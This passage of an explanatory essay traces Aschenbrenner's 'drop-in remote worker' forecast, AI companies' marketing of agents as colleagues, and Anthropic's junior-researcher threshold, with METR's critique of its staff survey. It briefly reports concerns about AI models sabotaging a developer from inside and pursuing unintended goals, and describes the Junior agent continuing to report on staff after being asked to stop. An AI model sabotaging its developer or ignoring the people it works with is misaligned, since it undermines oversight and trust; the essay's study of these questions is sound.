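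### The "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner expected the economic effects of all this to arrive rather suddenly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

The argument in "Situational Awareness" starts from the claim that a firm has to do a lot of "schlep", tedious work on changing its routines and building the necessary connections, before it gains much from weaker AI systems. A wholesaler that buys a chatbot, for example, has to decide which emails to send it, write instructions, connect it to the accounts, and teach the clerk when not to trust it. This explains why firms were slow to profit from AI only if the tedious work is the main obstacle. If the owner's main complaint is that the chatbot gets one invoice in twenty wrong, better connections to the accounts will not help much, and the chatbot has less unrealized value.

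Aschenbrenner then claimed that the drop-in remote worker would need far less of this work. In a footnote to the printed edition, he contrasts reworking a whole routine to get a 25% productivity gain from a chatbot with simply substituting an AI for an engineer. That substitution requires more than a capable system. Firms find it easy to take on people partly because they have long-established arrangements for it, including contracts, supervisors, references and the threat of dismissal. The owner of the wholesaler lets the clerk approve payments because everybody knows what happens to a clerk who steals. Someone would have to work out what happens when the program sends £40,000 to the wrong account, which is also tedious work, even if it is not technical.

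The argument also depends on timing. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that the tedious work of adapting to weaker systems would take longer than the unhobbling. Firms would still be adapting when the drop-in remote worker appeared and made that work unnecessary, and the economic value of AI would then jump. For that to happen, the remote worker must arrive quickly and nearly complete. If agents instead learned to match invoices one year, write to suppliers the next, and prepare the month's figures the year after, the wholesaler would hand over the job in pieces and the economic value would rise gradually.

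Aschenbrenner's second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, gives a reason to expect gradual change. He predicts that AI will be far better at some parts of a researcher's job than at others, and that the last tenth may be hard to automate. If so, the same is probably true of a clerk's job. He also hedged his prediction of a sonic boom, describing the jump as "somewhat discontinuous" and the time that firms take to adopt new technology as a "big uncertainty".

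Speed mattered to his argument for a financial reason. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he argued that a remote worker able to do even a fraction of their jobs would pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster. If those wages total $20 trillion, 5% of them would cover the cost. The argument is harder to test because, if it is right, disappointing AI sales before the remote worker arrives are no evidence that it isn't coming.

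### Three standards for the same event

The essay contains three different standards for what would exist by the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner moves between them without much warning.

"Situational Awareness" describes AGI in three ways. The first is the drop-in remote worker, an agent that a company can onboard and leave alone with a project. The second appears near the end of the chapter on AGI, where Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the AI systems will be able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, by which he means "all jobs that could be done remotely". The third is at the start of the chapter, where he claims that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He repeats this third description when he complains that people have begun to call any good chatbot AGI, and writes that by AGI he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs.

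An AI could meet any of these standards and fail another. An agent that joins the wholesaler and takes over from the clerk is a drop-in remote worker, but it may be no use to a patent lawyer, and would then fail the standard of all remote jobs. A system that does everything an AI researcher does might deal badly with angry customers. It might not be drop-in either, since an AI laboratory would be willing to reorganize around it. The standard of all remote jobs is the hardest of the three to meet, because it includes the work of AI researchers, who work at computers.

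Aschenbrenner's forecast of what would follow AGI depends on automating only one job, that of the AI researcher. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he writes in the second chapter. The job can be done entirely on a computer, and he thought it fairly simple: reading papers, having ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. He argued that AI systems able to do it would improve AI faster, and that the better systems would improve it faster still. This could happen even if robots and the automation of law and medicine lagged behind.

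He estimated how many such researchers there would be. By 2027 he expected the leading companies to have tens of millions of chips, each costing about $1 an hour to run. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. At the same 100 tokens a minute, a person gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match somewhere under 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left about 100 million researchers. He thought they would replace the few hundred people who did this work at a leading laboratory, and could make ten years of progress in algorithms, about five orders of magnitude, in one year or less.

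A million times as many researchers would not make progress a million times faster, because they would have to share the computers used for AI experiments. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important objection to his argument and credited the best version of it to his friend James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of people in machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, which suggests that progress is limited more by computers than by ideas. Aschenbrenner answered that many academics were working on the wrong problems and didn't know what the laboratories knew. He also argued that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. His argument required them to use the computers only ten times as well, not a million times, but he supported this claim mainly with colleagues' opinions and his own difficulty in imagining otherwise.

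He also set out a slower version, in which AI systems make AI research one and a half to two times as fast in 2026 or 2027. A year later, when they can do more than 90% of the job, research would be three times as fast, and it would reach the tenfold speed in 2028 or 2029. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any company outside the AI industry hiring a drop-in remote worker.

### What Aschenbrenner conceded

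Aschenbrenner wrote that "the error bars are large". His main worry was that developers were running out of internet text to train on, which he called the data wall. Meta's Llama 3 had been trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A widely used copy of much of the web contained about 30 trillion after the simplest duplicates were removed, and much of that was of poor quality. According to research he cites, training on the same text again stops helping after about sixteen passes.

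He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for this reason, in which case language models might matter as much as the internet did without becoming AGI. He guessed that the laboratories would get round the problem by having models practise, as a student works through a textbook's exercises instead of skimming it. He based this partly on the optimism of people inside the industry, who he noted would not be publishing their results.

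Aschenbrenner allowed that unhobbling might also fall short and leave the world with expert chatbots but no expert co-workers. He argued that the growth of effective compute could not last, because by the early 2030s companies would be spending about as much as they could afford and chips would already be fully specialised for AI. If AGI had not arrived within five to ten years, he thought, it might be a long way off. His forecast was therefore not limited to 2027. By his reasoning, someone who thinks AGI needs eight more OOMs, rather than the five he guessed, would still expect it around the end of the decade.

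These concessions are hard to reconcile with his more confident claims. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," which is much easier to defend than his later statement in the same chapter that "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

### The first objections

*Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, a critique posted on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, objects mostly to the essay's tone, which it calls nationalistic and close to propaganda. It also makes the serious point that the essay's definition of AGI changes. In some places AGI is as clever as a person with a doctorate, a standard most people would not meet, and in others it is merely human-level. The scale from preschooler to expert shifts in a similar way. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because of a few things it could do, and ignored that a preschooler can learn almost anything,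 while GPT-2 could not plan its own learning at all. Yet the automated researchers at the other end of the scale are supposed to learn constantly.

A LessWrong reader fairly replied that the critique gave no reason to think AGI was far away. A stronger defence is that Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and his second chapter depends only on that definition. The critique is more damaging to the school comparison. If GPT-2 never had the ability that lets a preschooler grow up into a researcher, then adding OOMs would not obviously produce one.

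Another early reader focused on the step from chatbot to agent and thought the gap looked large and hard to close. In this reader's experience with programming tools, longer contexts had helped less than expected because models lost track of what they were doing. The proposal to let models work on millions of tokens therefore assumed they could stay on course, which was the problem it was meant to solve. Aschenbrenner suggested only that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) might teach a model to check its work and make plans. He admitted in a footnote that this would take a new kind of training.

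The best answer to this objection was o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. The same reader then conceded that using more computing power when answering did seem to improve reasoning, and supposed that Aschenbrenner had known more than he could say. This settles part of the objection. Reasoning for longer about a hard problem is one of the skills a model needs for a month of office work, but it doesn't enable the model to remember what the owner said in the first week.

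Trent Kannegieter (2024) made the most detailed case against the forecast in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. He argued that the forecast rested on several unproven assumptions: that GPT-4 was as clever as a good high-school student, that models can reason, that data will not run short, and that researchers will stop models from making things up. He pointed out that high-school students can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. He thought unhobbling would not help, because a model with internet access still has to judge which pages are reliable.

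As evidence about reasoning, he relied on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84% and the best AI system had reached 43% by July 2024. This evidence is now out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported that one of Anthropic's models scored 97.5% on the original version.

His argument about reliability has lasted better, and it applies directly to an unsupervised worker. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task without an error only about 37% of the time, and a project that takes weeks has many more steps. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that people also make mistakes, and manage long projects because they catch most of them. He thought that longer thinking would give models error correction, among other things. The disagreement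 is then over whether models can learn to notice their own errors, which was an open question when both men wrote.

Kannegieter accepted that these problems could all be solved, but concluded that it would take longer than three years. He cared about the date because a government that expects a decisive contest by 2027 may justify almost anything to win it, whereas one that expects ten more years has time for safety research. He also noticed that Aschenbrenner's headlines are much more definite than the text beneath them, where he expresses his doubts.

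### How readers passed the idea on

News coverage spread the forecast more than the phrase "drop-in remote worker." Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a list of ten takeaways, includes the prediction of an agent "like a coworker" by 2027 and the claim about AI researchers, but not the phrase. It also notes that Aschenbrenner was an investor in AI and that only a minority in the industry shared his view of AGI. According to one Axios editor, most experts did not believe language models would lead to AGI but still thought the technology was valuable.

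On September 30, 2024, Aschenbrenner discussed the essay at Stanford with Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies how digital technology affects work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab advertised the event with the essay's own chapter summaries, which describe the move "from chatbot to agent" but again omit "drop-in remote worker". The seminar still presented the forecast to people who study technology adoption, for whom the claim about easy integration would be the interesting part. By November, the essay was also being taught to undergraduates at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, with a set of slides on the first chapter, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024).

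The phrase spread through summaries that readers wrote for one another. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a forum post, tells readers in a section headed "The Drop-In Remote Worker" to expect millions of such workers instead of a "ChatGPT-6". Its sequel, *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, treats the drop-in remote worker as the starting point for the argument about automated AI research. Aschenbrenner had made that connection in one paragraph of his second chapter, where he calls the AI systems of the near future "essentially drop-in remote workers". In the summary it became the main link between the two chapters, and someone who read only the summary could easily have thought that the office worker and the AI researcher were the same milestone.

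## Why do AI companies describe their products as colleagues?

Companies use much the same words to compare AI with colleagues when they define AGI, forecast what AI will do, and sell products. If a company defined AGI as a virtual co-worker, predicted that virtual co-workers would arrive next year, and then sold an "AI co-worker" for $20 a month, a customer could reasonably conclude that the product was AGI.

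### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

Cognition, an American start-up, launched Devin on March 12, 2024, nearly three months before Aschenbrenner cited it as an early example of an AI colleague. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Scott Wu (2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate". Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser, which Wu described as everything a human would need to do the work. The announcement ended with the heading "Hire Devin" and an invitation to join the waiting list.

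In a post on X the same day, Cognition (2024) added that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies and completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. A human applicant might list the same things on a CV. The only measurement came from SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems try to fix faults that people have reported in open-source software. On a random quarter of the test, Devin fixed 13.86% of the faults without help. The best earlier system had fixed 1.96% without help and 4.80% when told which files to edit. Devin therefore fixed about seven times as many faults as the best earlier system working without help, but still failed to fix about six out of seven.

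Cognition began selling Devin to all engineering teams that December, at $500 a month regardless of team size. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, said Devin seemed less useful to working engineers than a code editor with built-in AI, but might do work that firms would otherwise give to interns or junior staff.

*Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) describes how Cognition tried to grade Devin, its AI coding agent, on the kind of chart that firms use to rank engineers. The staff found this difficult because human engineers tend to cluster around one level, while Devin was senior at understanding code and junior at writing it. It did best on clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Customers were accepting 67% of the code changes it proposed, up from 34% a year earlier.

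These are Cognition's own figures. Amplifying, which tracks AI coding agents, examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in the summer of 2026 and found that people had accepted 60.3% of Devin's 63,599 proposals over eight weeks. Cognition's figure presumably includes private code, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality, since 95.1% of the accepted proposals had no record of a review on GitHub.

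### Amodei's definition and Altman's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the comparison to define "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He preferred that term to AGI because AGI reminded people of science fiction, TIME later reported. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and have all the "interfaces" available to "a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. He thought it could come as early as 2026, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

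Amodei's definition of powerful AI takes only the AI's equipment from the remote worker. A program with that equipment that kept a company's accounts perfectly but could do nothing else would fall far short of the definition, which also requires proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Devin had some of the equipment in March 2024.

In a January 6, 2025 post called "Reflections", Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and have a real effect on what companies produce. VentureBeat (2025) also quoted his statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", though the statement included no date for building it.

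Altman had hedged with "may" and put "join the workforce" in quotation marks. The next day HR Grapevine, a site for personnel managers, reported the forecast under the headline *We could be working alongside virtual employees by the end of 2025* (2025). The news site NDTV changed "may" to "will" in the summary of its article *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). Being an employee involves much more than having some effect on output, so readers who saw only the headlines could have expected much more than Altman had predicted.

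Altman (2025) was more careful the following month in *Three Observations*. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and loosely defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Separately, he wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". His example was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, lack the biggest new ideas, and be surprisingly bad at some things.

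In 2022 Altman used the remote co-worker to explain what AGI was. By 2025 he described his virtual co-worker as a junior employee and no longer used it to explain AGI. The change matters to anyone using the remote worker as a milestone, because an agent could meet Altman's 2025 description and fall well short of his 2022 one. It would also fall short of Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, which could be left alone with a project for weeks. To make up for each agent's limited ability, Altman asked readers to imagine 1,000 of them, or a million, in every field of knowledge work, but he did not explain who would supervise them.

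Anthropic's phrase was "virtual collaborator". Amodei was using it by January 20, 2025, when he told a TIME dinner in Davos, during the World Economic Forum, to expect "virtual collaborators" that work "a lot like a co-worker". He gave *The Wall Street Journal* a fuller account at the forum, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes. The collaborator would write and test code, draft documents, message colleagues, and check in with its user "every once in a while". Amodei suspected a very strong version would arrive that year, perhaps in the first half, but added, "I'm not promising."

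On a Davos panel, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, both promoted a product and made a forecast. He said Anthropic was working on a virtual collaborator that could open Google Docs and use Slack, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He also expected, with what he called relative confidence, that within two or three years models in the workplace would gradually become better than people at almost everything. A customer could buy the collaborator without believing this forecast, and the collaborator could be useful even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

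### AI employees for sale

By 2026 the word "employee" had become common in advertising for AI products. In *Beyond Agents*, the start-up StackAI promises "AI that works like an employee you onboard" and gives each agent a computer, access to the firm's tools and other agents to work with. Viktor, a rival that works inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, defines an AI employee as software that logs into a company's tools and does the work, "not a chatbot you supervise". However, its makers also tell customers that it waits for their approval before doing anything irreversible, which most people would consider a form of supervision.

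The language has spread beyond start-ups. On July 29, 2026, People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, introduced its "No. 001 AI digital employee", an office program that lets managers evaluate and trace its work. People's Daily Online (2026) presented the program as a move from having AI technology to creating value with it.

Kuse, a start-up that sells mainly to small firms, has taken the comparison further than most with a product called Junior. Its press release, *Junior Debuts as the First AI Employee for Any Role* (2026), describes Junior as "like Devin, but for any role". Junior has its own phone number, Gmail address, Slack profile and calendar, and it speaks and listens on video calls. Without waiting for instructions, it repeatedly checks for unread messages, new emails and overdue tasks, then sends reminders or starts on something itself.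 Bloomberg's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won’t Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) opens with Junior messaging staff at 5:47 on a Monday morning because nobody had followed up three sales proposals.

Kuse's founder, Xiankun Wu, says that Junior handles about 80% of the company's internal communication and starts nearly half of its sales calls. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported in *華裔新創推出「AI員工」會向老闆打小報告 還能做這些事* that more than 2,000 firms had joined the waiting list by the spring and that a demonstration required a $500 deposit. Far fewer were using Junior; Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, put the number at more than ten teams, a figure that also came from the company.

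Kuse charges from $2,000 a month for what it calls a full-time deployment, with cheaper tiers for lighter use. That comes to $24,000 a year, or $11.54 an hour for a forty-hour week. A full-time worker on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns $15,080 a year, though many states require more, and experienced office staff usually earn far more than $24,000. Junior runs day and night, which would bring the price down to $2.74 an hour, but only for a firm with enough work to fill all 168 hours of the week.

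The wholesaler's owner would also have to add the cost of checking Junior's work. If her time is worth $50 an hour and she spends five hours a week on it, the annual cost rises to $37,000. The comparison with a salary also holds only if Junior replaces an employee. If the clerk stays to deal with the auditor and the difficult suppliers, the owner is paying for both, and Junior is worth its price only if enough extra work gets done.

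Aki Fuchigami runs OPTI, a Japanese tax technology company that was an early customer of Junior. He said his firm treats Junior as a new employee who needs guidance and close supervision until it has earned trust, according to Ngày Nay's *Ra mắt "đồng nghiệp AI" chủ động thúc đẩy tiến độ*, a Vietnamese summary of Bloomberg's report. Kuse's guide for buyers, *AI Employees*, similarly recommends starting with one recurring task, such as a weekly report, rather than a broad role, and defining the task's inputs and expected outputs. This advice is sensible, but it describes something much more limited than an employee for any role.

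Some of Kuse's own staff disliked Junior, their new colleague. One told it to relax and stop telling tales to the boss, but it carried on. The staff eventually set up a Slack channel where they could talk without it. The backlash was modest, and most of what is known about it comes from Kuse, which mentioned the humans-only channel in its press release. The company also quoted colleagues who described Junior as "pushing people harder than any human manager", apparently as a recommendation. The complaint would be more serious at a firm that had bought Junior, because the staff there would have no stake in the product's success and might wonder who else it was reporting on.

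### What does onboarding an AI involve?

Aschenbrenner suggested addressing the onboarding problem by giving a model a great deal of material to read at once. The companies selling AI colleagues mostly store the material instead and search it as needed.

A customer first sets up accounts and permissions for the program, much as it would for a new clerk. Kuse connects Junior to a firm's Google, Slack and Zoom accounts through OAuth, a standard way to give a program access without revealing anyone's password. According to Kuse, Junior then works under the same permissions as a human employee and leaves the same records for auditors. At the wholesaler, the owner could let the program read invoices but not approve payments. This part of hiring is easy to copy because an account works the same way whether a person or a program logs into it.

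The program then needs information about how the office does things. Cognition's *Knowledge Onboarding* explains that Devin gets this from stored notes. Devin scans the code the customer has given it access to and drafts notes on how the code works, which Cognition advises people to check for mistakes and gaps. People can also write their own notes. Each note has a trigger, which describes when Devin should retrieve it. If a note always applies, a customer can pin it to a project, and Devin will use it in every session on that project.

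Suppose the wholesaler had an agent that worked this way. The clerk might write a note that one supplier bills two deliveries together, and set that supplier's invoices as the trigger for retrieving it. When an invoice for forty chairs arrived against an order for thirty-eight, the agent would retrieve the note and look for the other order. If the supplier instead phoned to complain about a late payment, the trigger might not match, and the agent might handle the call without the note. A human clerk forgets things too, but would probably connect the complaint to the billing arrangement.

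Microsoft's documentation describes a similar system, Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep online services running. In *Team onboarding for Azure SRE Agent*, the customer tells the agent who is on call, which services they look after and how the team handles faults. The agent can keep what it learns from the conversation "just as if you uploaded a file", Microsoft says elsewhere. When an engineer asks a question, the agent searches its records of past faults, facts people have asked it to save and documents they have uploaded, according to *Memory & Knowledge*. It also stores lessons from each conversation automatically. The "memory" is therefore a growing, searchable collection of text, and adding to it does not change the underlying language model.

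This resembles a new hire's learning in some respects. The agent reads the documents a recruit would read, and its work improves as the collection grows. Devin can also propose new notes during a conversation, much as a recruit might write down a useful answer. But the resemblance is weaker when it comes to learning from practice and correction. Cognition found that Devin usually did worse when people kept adding instructions after it had started a task, whereas a human junior can be talked through a problem.

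Devin's working environment also returns to a saved state at the start of every session. Cognition's *Devin December '24 Product Update* (2024) tells customers that Devin needs onboarding "just like any new human engineer", but then compares working without the proper setup to having your laptop and part of your memory wiped before every task, a problem human engineers don't have.

Stored notes have a large advantage over human learning because any number of copies of an AI can use them at once. A firm that hired a hundred engineers for a job would have to explain it to all of them, but many copies of Devin can work in parallel from the same instructions. Cognition reports that when a bank had to convert hundreds of thousands of files from an old system, Devin took three to four hours per file, compared with 30 to 40 for a human engineer.

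Kuse claims more for Junior, saying that after six months it understands an organisation in a fundamentally different way "because it was there for every decision", not because somebody updated a collection of documents. Kuse made this claim on the day it launched the product, so no outside customer could have tested it. Junior also has access only to what reaches its records, so it will miss a decision that the wholesaler's owner and clerk make in the car park unless somebody writes it down.

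Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in remote worker to spare firms most of the tedious work of adapting to AI. These products still require some of it, because somebody has to check the notes, write the triggers, choose the permissions and decide which actions need approval. Kuse admits that customers need time in the first week to train Junior, though that is much better than two years of consultants. The work is easiest for a firm that already writes everything down, which a small wholesaler probably doesn't do.

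### What do companies gain from the comparison?

The simplest explanation is that people already know how to work with a colleague. A manager who has never used an agent knows that a new recruit needs documents, a clear first task and somebody to check the results. Cognition draws on this in its instructions, where it tells customers to think of stored notes as onboarding a new employee, and Fuchigami made the same comparison when he explained how his firm handled Junior. The comparison's use in manuals is good evidence for this explanation, because there it helps customers who have already paid. It can also mislead them. Cognition conceded that engineers had to learn how to "manage" Devin, partly because coaching it halfway through a task, as they would a person, did not work well.

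Companies may also call a product a colleague to make its price seem reasonable. Junior's $2,000 a month looks absurd next to a $20 chatbot subscription but cheap next to a salary, a comparison *Financial Express* makes. However, the prices of AI colleagues vary far too much to be based on wages, which suggests that buyers don't generally accept the comparison.

| Product | Lowest advertised price | Cost over a year |
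|---|---|---|
| Devin, December 2024 | $500 a month for a team | $6,000 |
| Devin 2.0, 2025 | $20 a month, plus charges for heavier use | $240 or more |
| Viktor, team plan | $100 a month for a team | $1,200 |
| Junior, full-time deployment | $2,000 a month | $24,000 |

The fall in Devin's price is the best evidence against the idea that AI companies base their prices on wages. Cognition's *Devin is now generally available* (2024) gives the original price as $500, and VentureBeat reported a cut to a $20 minimum a few months later, with usage charged at $2.25 per unit of computing. The plans differ, so the price fell less for a busy team than the table shows. But software engineers' wages had not fallen by anything like 96% in the meantime, and Cognition now charged for computing, which is a cost to the seller unrelated to salaries.

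Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that this will happen generally, because the supply of agents will be nearly unlimited and competition will push their price down to the cost of running them. Altman estimated in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If both are right, a salary is the most a seller can charge, and only until a rival offers a similar product. Kuse could still charge more for a while if Junior's knowledge of a firm made it hard to replace, which may be one reason to stress its memory.

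The comparison may also appeal to investors, because firms spend far more on wages than on software. Aschenbrenner had justified a trillion-dollar computing cluster by pointing to white-collar wages. Contrary Research's *Cognition*, an investor's profile of the company, describes its vision as "a scalable alternative to human engineering labor". In his launch post, Scott Wu named Patrick and John Collison among Cognition's supporters, and both also backed Aschenbrenner's investment firm. This evidence doesn't show that calling the product a "teammate" helped raise any money. Investors could also like Cognition for its revenue, which was running at about $492 million a year by May 2026, according to Amplifying's *Devin*.

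Finally, the people who use the comparison may believe it. The case is strongest for Amodei. He published his definition before Anthropic had a virtual collaborator to sell and kept to it fifteen months later. At Davos he asked whether such systems would be safe, whether they would be "wreaking havoc", and what would happen to people's jobs, which a salesman would not usually ask about his own product. Altman listed weaknesses of the AI co-worker he was forecasting. Both men's companies would profit if customers and investors believed them, but their forecasts could still be sincere. Kuse's claim is harder to read as a sincere description of the present, because Kuse warns buyers in its own guide against starting with the broad roles that its advertising promises to fill.

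### OpenAI's principles of 2026

On April 26, 2026, while other companies were advertising AI employees, OpenAI published a statement of its aims that does not mention co-workers. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five commitments: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It uses the term "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the 2018 Charter, which is less than half as long. The new principles also omit the Charter's definition of AGI, with its standard of "economically valuable work", and do not replace it.

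One of the two remaining mentions of AGI replaces the Charter's promise that OpenAI would help a rival close to building it. Altman expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is vaguer and, unlike the Charter's promise, doesn't depend on a definition of AGI.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a German news report, summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question", since much of the text concerns who will control AI. Altman compares AI with steam engines and electricity and writes about what people will be able to do with it. He had used both kinds of language in *Three Observations*, where AGI was "just another tool" in one paragraph and agents were future co-workers a few paragraphs later. The choice may depend on the audience. An employer may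 be pleased to hear about a colleague who costs $24,000 a year, but the employer's staff, who are also members of the public, have less reason to be.

Altman may also have had legal reasons to avoid defining AGI. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he wrote that his use of the term did not change the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its partner and investor. Talking loosely about AGI could apparently cause trouble that talking about co-workers would not. But he gave no such reason in 2026, and a set of general principles may need a definition less than a charter does.

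OpenAI still uses the term AGI. The Charter remains on its website with the definition intact, and the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on June 3 begins with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

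## How did job-replacement tests enter AI companies' safety rules?

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic added the replacement of its own junior researchers to the list of events that would require it to strengthen its safeguards. A company risks little by loosely comparing its product to a colleague in an advertisement, but Anthropic had now put the comparison in a rule, so someone would have to decide whether a model matched the employee.

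The rule is part of a kind of document, often called a frontier safety framework, that several AI companies publish. In it, a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, says it will test new models for them, and promises stronger protections for any model that has one. Anthropic first published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause development if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

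Most of the abilities on these lists are plainly dangerous, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The danger of being able to do an office job is less obvious.

### A junior researcher as a warning sign

The new threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) covered any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic set it because it thought AI systems able to do AI research might improve faster than anyone could test them, and could give early warning that AI was about to automate research in other fields. Four months earlier, Aschenbrenner had made the job of AI researcher the centre of his forecast.

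Anthropic became more specific in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which said the danger at this level came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and much less from thieves stealing a model. An AI doing a researcher's job would need a researcher's access, and could misuse it.

Anthropic defined the alternative, dramatic acceleration, as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. It estimated that over that period the computing power used to train the leading models grew 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training added a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year in effective compute. Two years of progress is therefore 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner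 expected automated researchers to achieve about five orders of magnitude in a year from algorithms alone, which would be well above Anthropic's threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic separated the two standards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), calling the junior researcher standard "AI R&D-4" and the dramatic acceleration standard "AI R&D-5". A model that reached AI R&D-4 would need security strong enough to prevent theft by criminals and other attackers without government backing. Anthropic would also have to write an "affirmative case", a document describing the main risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend and how the company had reduced them. A model that reached AI R&D-5 would need security against governments too.

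Anthropic at first tested for some of the skills a researcher needs rather than the whole job. It checked whether a model could complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and reasoned that a model that failed at these could not be a researcher. A model that passed might still be unable to do work that takes much longer, so the method is useful only as long as models keep failing.

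### Sixteen colleagues and a survey

Models had stopped failing the tests by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, the company's published report on how it tested the model, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

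Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job, even with the improvements in scaffolding that they expected soon. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and improving it is a form of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. Some of the 16 thought that Opus 4.6 could already automate such a job if the scaffolding were powerful enough. The tests gave this view some support, as an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's score on one evaluation.

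Anthropic stressed that its threshold requires "robust, long-horizon competence", so a model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks and still not meet it. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 would lack a remote engineer's broad, collaborative problem-solving even with the same information and access. This is close to Aschenbrenner's distinction between a clever chatbot and a drop-in remote worker.

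METR examined the survey for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could within three months be a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

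Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, so METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in its report.

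METR had only summaries of these conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any change of mind could only be toward less risk. The survey's framing also favored answers that implied less risk. Its title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the threshold applied, and the table containing the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, a subject it had studied in controlled trials with programmers.

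The 50% option is the most serious of these faults because Anthropic had promised in its 2025 policy to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Fifteen people each judging that a model is more likely than not to be below the threshold does not show that it is far below.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests. The model had also been on sale for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

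The survey used for the job test had very little practical effect, less than its critics' complaints might suggest. Opus 4.6 already had the security that AI R&D-4 required. When Anthropic released the previous model, it also promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the AI R&D-4 standard, for every frontier model more capable than that one. It explained on its policy updates page (2026) that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Both protections applied even if the 16 employees were wrong, which was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty.

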